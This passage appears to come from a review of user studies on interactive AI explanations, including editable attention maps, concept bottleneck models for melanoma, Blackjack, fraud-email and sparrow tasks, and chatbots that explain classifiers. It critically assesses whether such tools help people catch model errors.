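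People also predicted whether the system would answer correctly using an attention map they had drawn, and they improved substantially at this. But by then they had seen the system's original answer and knew whether it was right. Someone who has just moved the attention from a truck to an empty patch of sky can expect a wrong answer without knowing much about the system. A hand-drawn map may also differ from any the system would produce, so the system's response to it may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. Alipour and colleagues suggest that several rounds of redrawing might teach people more than a single round.

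*Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) compared a fixed display with one people could edit. Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise accepted or rejected a classifier's labels for photographs of birds. Half the labels were wrong. The fixed display showed five training images and marked the patches that best matched the photograph. In the editable version, people could also choose which patches of the photograph the classifier should use and see whether its label changed. They could do this several times per photograph, and did it about twice.

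Over 1,400 decisions, people were right 72.68% of the time with the fixed display and 73.57% with the editable one. They caught 60.13% of the classifier's errors with the fixed display and 59.39% with the editable one. The study had so few participants that it could have missed an overall gain of five or six percentage points, but it showed no sign of better error detection. Because the classifier's label was always visible, the study measured joint decisions by person and classifier.

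People seem to have taken a stable label as a sign that the classifier was right. They accepted 91% of right labels that stayed the same after their edits, but 75% of right labels that changed. They rejected 53% of wrong labels that stayed the same, compared with 62% to 65% of those that changed. The published averages imply that roughly three quarters of right labels stayed the same, compared with 28% to 47% of wrong ones. Stability was therefore some evidence that a label was right, but someone who relied on it alone would have scored about 64% to 73%, no better than people did with the fixed display.

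### Editing named concepts

A concept bottleneck model gives people something easier to edit than a heat map. It works in two stages:

$$c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(c)$$

The first stage, $g$, checks an input $x$ for named concepts, such as "striped chest", and records in a list $c$ whether it detected each one. The second stage, $f$, computes the label $\hat y$ from this list alone. If the model fails to detect a sparrow's striped chest and predicts the wrong species, a user can mark the concept as present and see whether the label changes. Even without editing the list, the user can see which concepts the model failed to detect.

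In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested such a model with 12 doctors with expertise in dermatology. Each doctor examined ten photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. Only seven doctors edited any concepts. They made 93 changes, 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. Doctors who edited concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

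Doctors agreed with the model's original diagnosis on 66% of the cases they edited, compared with 82% of other cases. Furby and colleagues take this as evidence that editing brought trust closer to the model's accuracy. But doctors' rate of agreement can match a model's accuracy even if they accept some wrong diagnoses and reject some correct ones. The doctors may also have edited the cases they already doubted, so editing may not have caused the lower agreement.

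In the same paper's experiment with laypeople, 104 people played Blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. People who saw a fixed list of the model's concepts chose better moves than people who saw only its suggestion (p = 0.042, one-tailed). Of the 52 people who could edit the concepts, 23 did, and they didn't do significantly better than the 29 who didn't (p = 0.195).

The paper warns that editing can lead to excessive trust, because people agreed with the model on 87% of the moves where they edited the concepts and 77% of the moves where they didn't. But it counted a move as agreement if it matched any suggestion the model made, before or after an edit, so someone who changed the concepts until the model suggested the move they wanted would count as agreeing. People agreed with the model's original suggestion about 77% of the time whether or not they edited. Both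 experiments measured joint decisions by people and the model, and the paper doesn't report how often people caught the model's errors in either one.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger experiments, with 705 people in total, and does report some results for the model's errors. People judged whether emails were fraudulent in one experiment and sorted photographs of sparrows into two species in the other. Each person judged ten cases. The model got eight of them right, so someone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

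| Task | No AI | Label only | Label and fixed concepts | Label and editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

Letting people edit the concepts made no significant difference compared with showing them a fixed list. In the email task, the fixed list helped people catch the model's errors. They were right 68% of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The overall scores imply that both groups were right about 87% of the time when the model was right, so the list seems to have done more than make people doubt the model. With sparrows, the fixed list gave no significant advantage on the model's errors, and the overall scores suggest it may even have made people slightly worse at catching them. These results are less certain than the overall scores because each person saw only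 two errors.

More than a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email task and 30 of 86 in the sparrow task). Those who did edit used the controls sensibly. In the sparrow task, they changed 33% of the concepts the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right. Excluding the people who never edited raised the score for editable concepts from 83% to 86%, significantly above the score for labels alone, and raised accuracy on the model's errors from 60% to 65%. Excluding them made no difference in the email task, where it is harder to tell whether a concept such as "time pressure" is present.

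People who choose to edit may simply be more careful, so the higher sparrow score doesn't prove that editing caused the improvement. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it can't fully explain the result, because leaving out the same kind of people didn't improve the email results. This only partly answers the objection, since careful people may have more of an advantage when the concepts are easy to see. The experiments also measured joint decisions and never asked people to predict where the model would fail. The researchers deliberately gave no feedback, partly to limit learning.

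### Asking questions about a display

People can also probe a static explanation by asking a person or a chatbot about it. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups. One group discussed static explanations of image classifiers with a chatbot trained to do this, another used a general chatbot, and the third read about the explanations on their own. Before and after, participants chose the most accurate of three classifiers using only the explanations. The group with the trained chatbot did best. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with the same kind of test, in which human experts answered the questions.

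This test does concern competence, because people had to judge which classifier would do best on pictures they hadn't seen. But picking the best of three systems doesn't require knowing where any of them fails. The chatbot answered questions about the explanations and the methods behind them but didn't let people try new pictures on the classifiers, so any benefit came from understanding a fixed display better.
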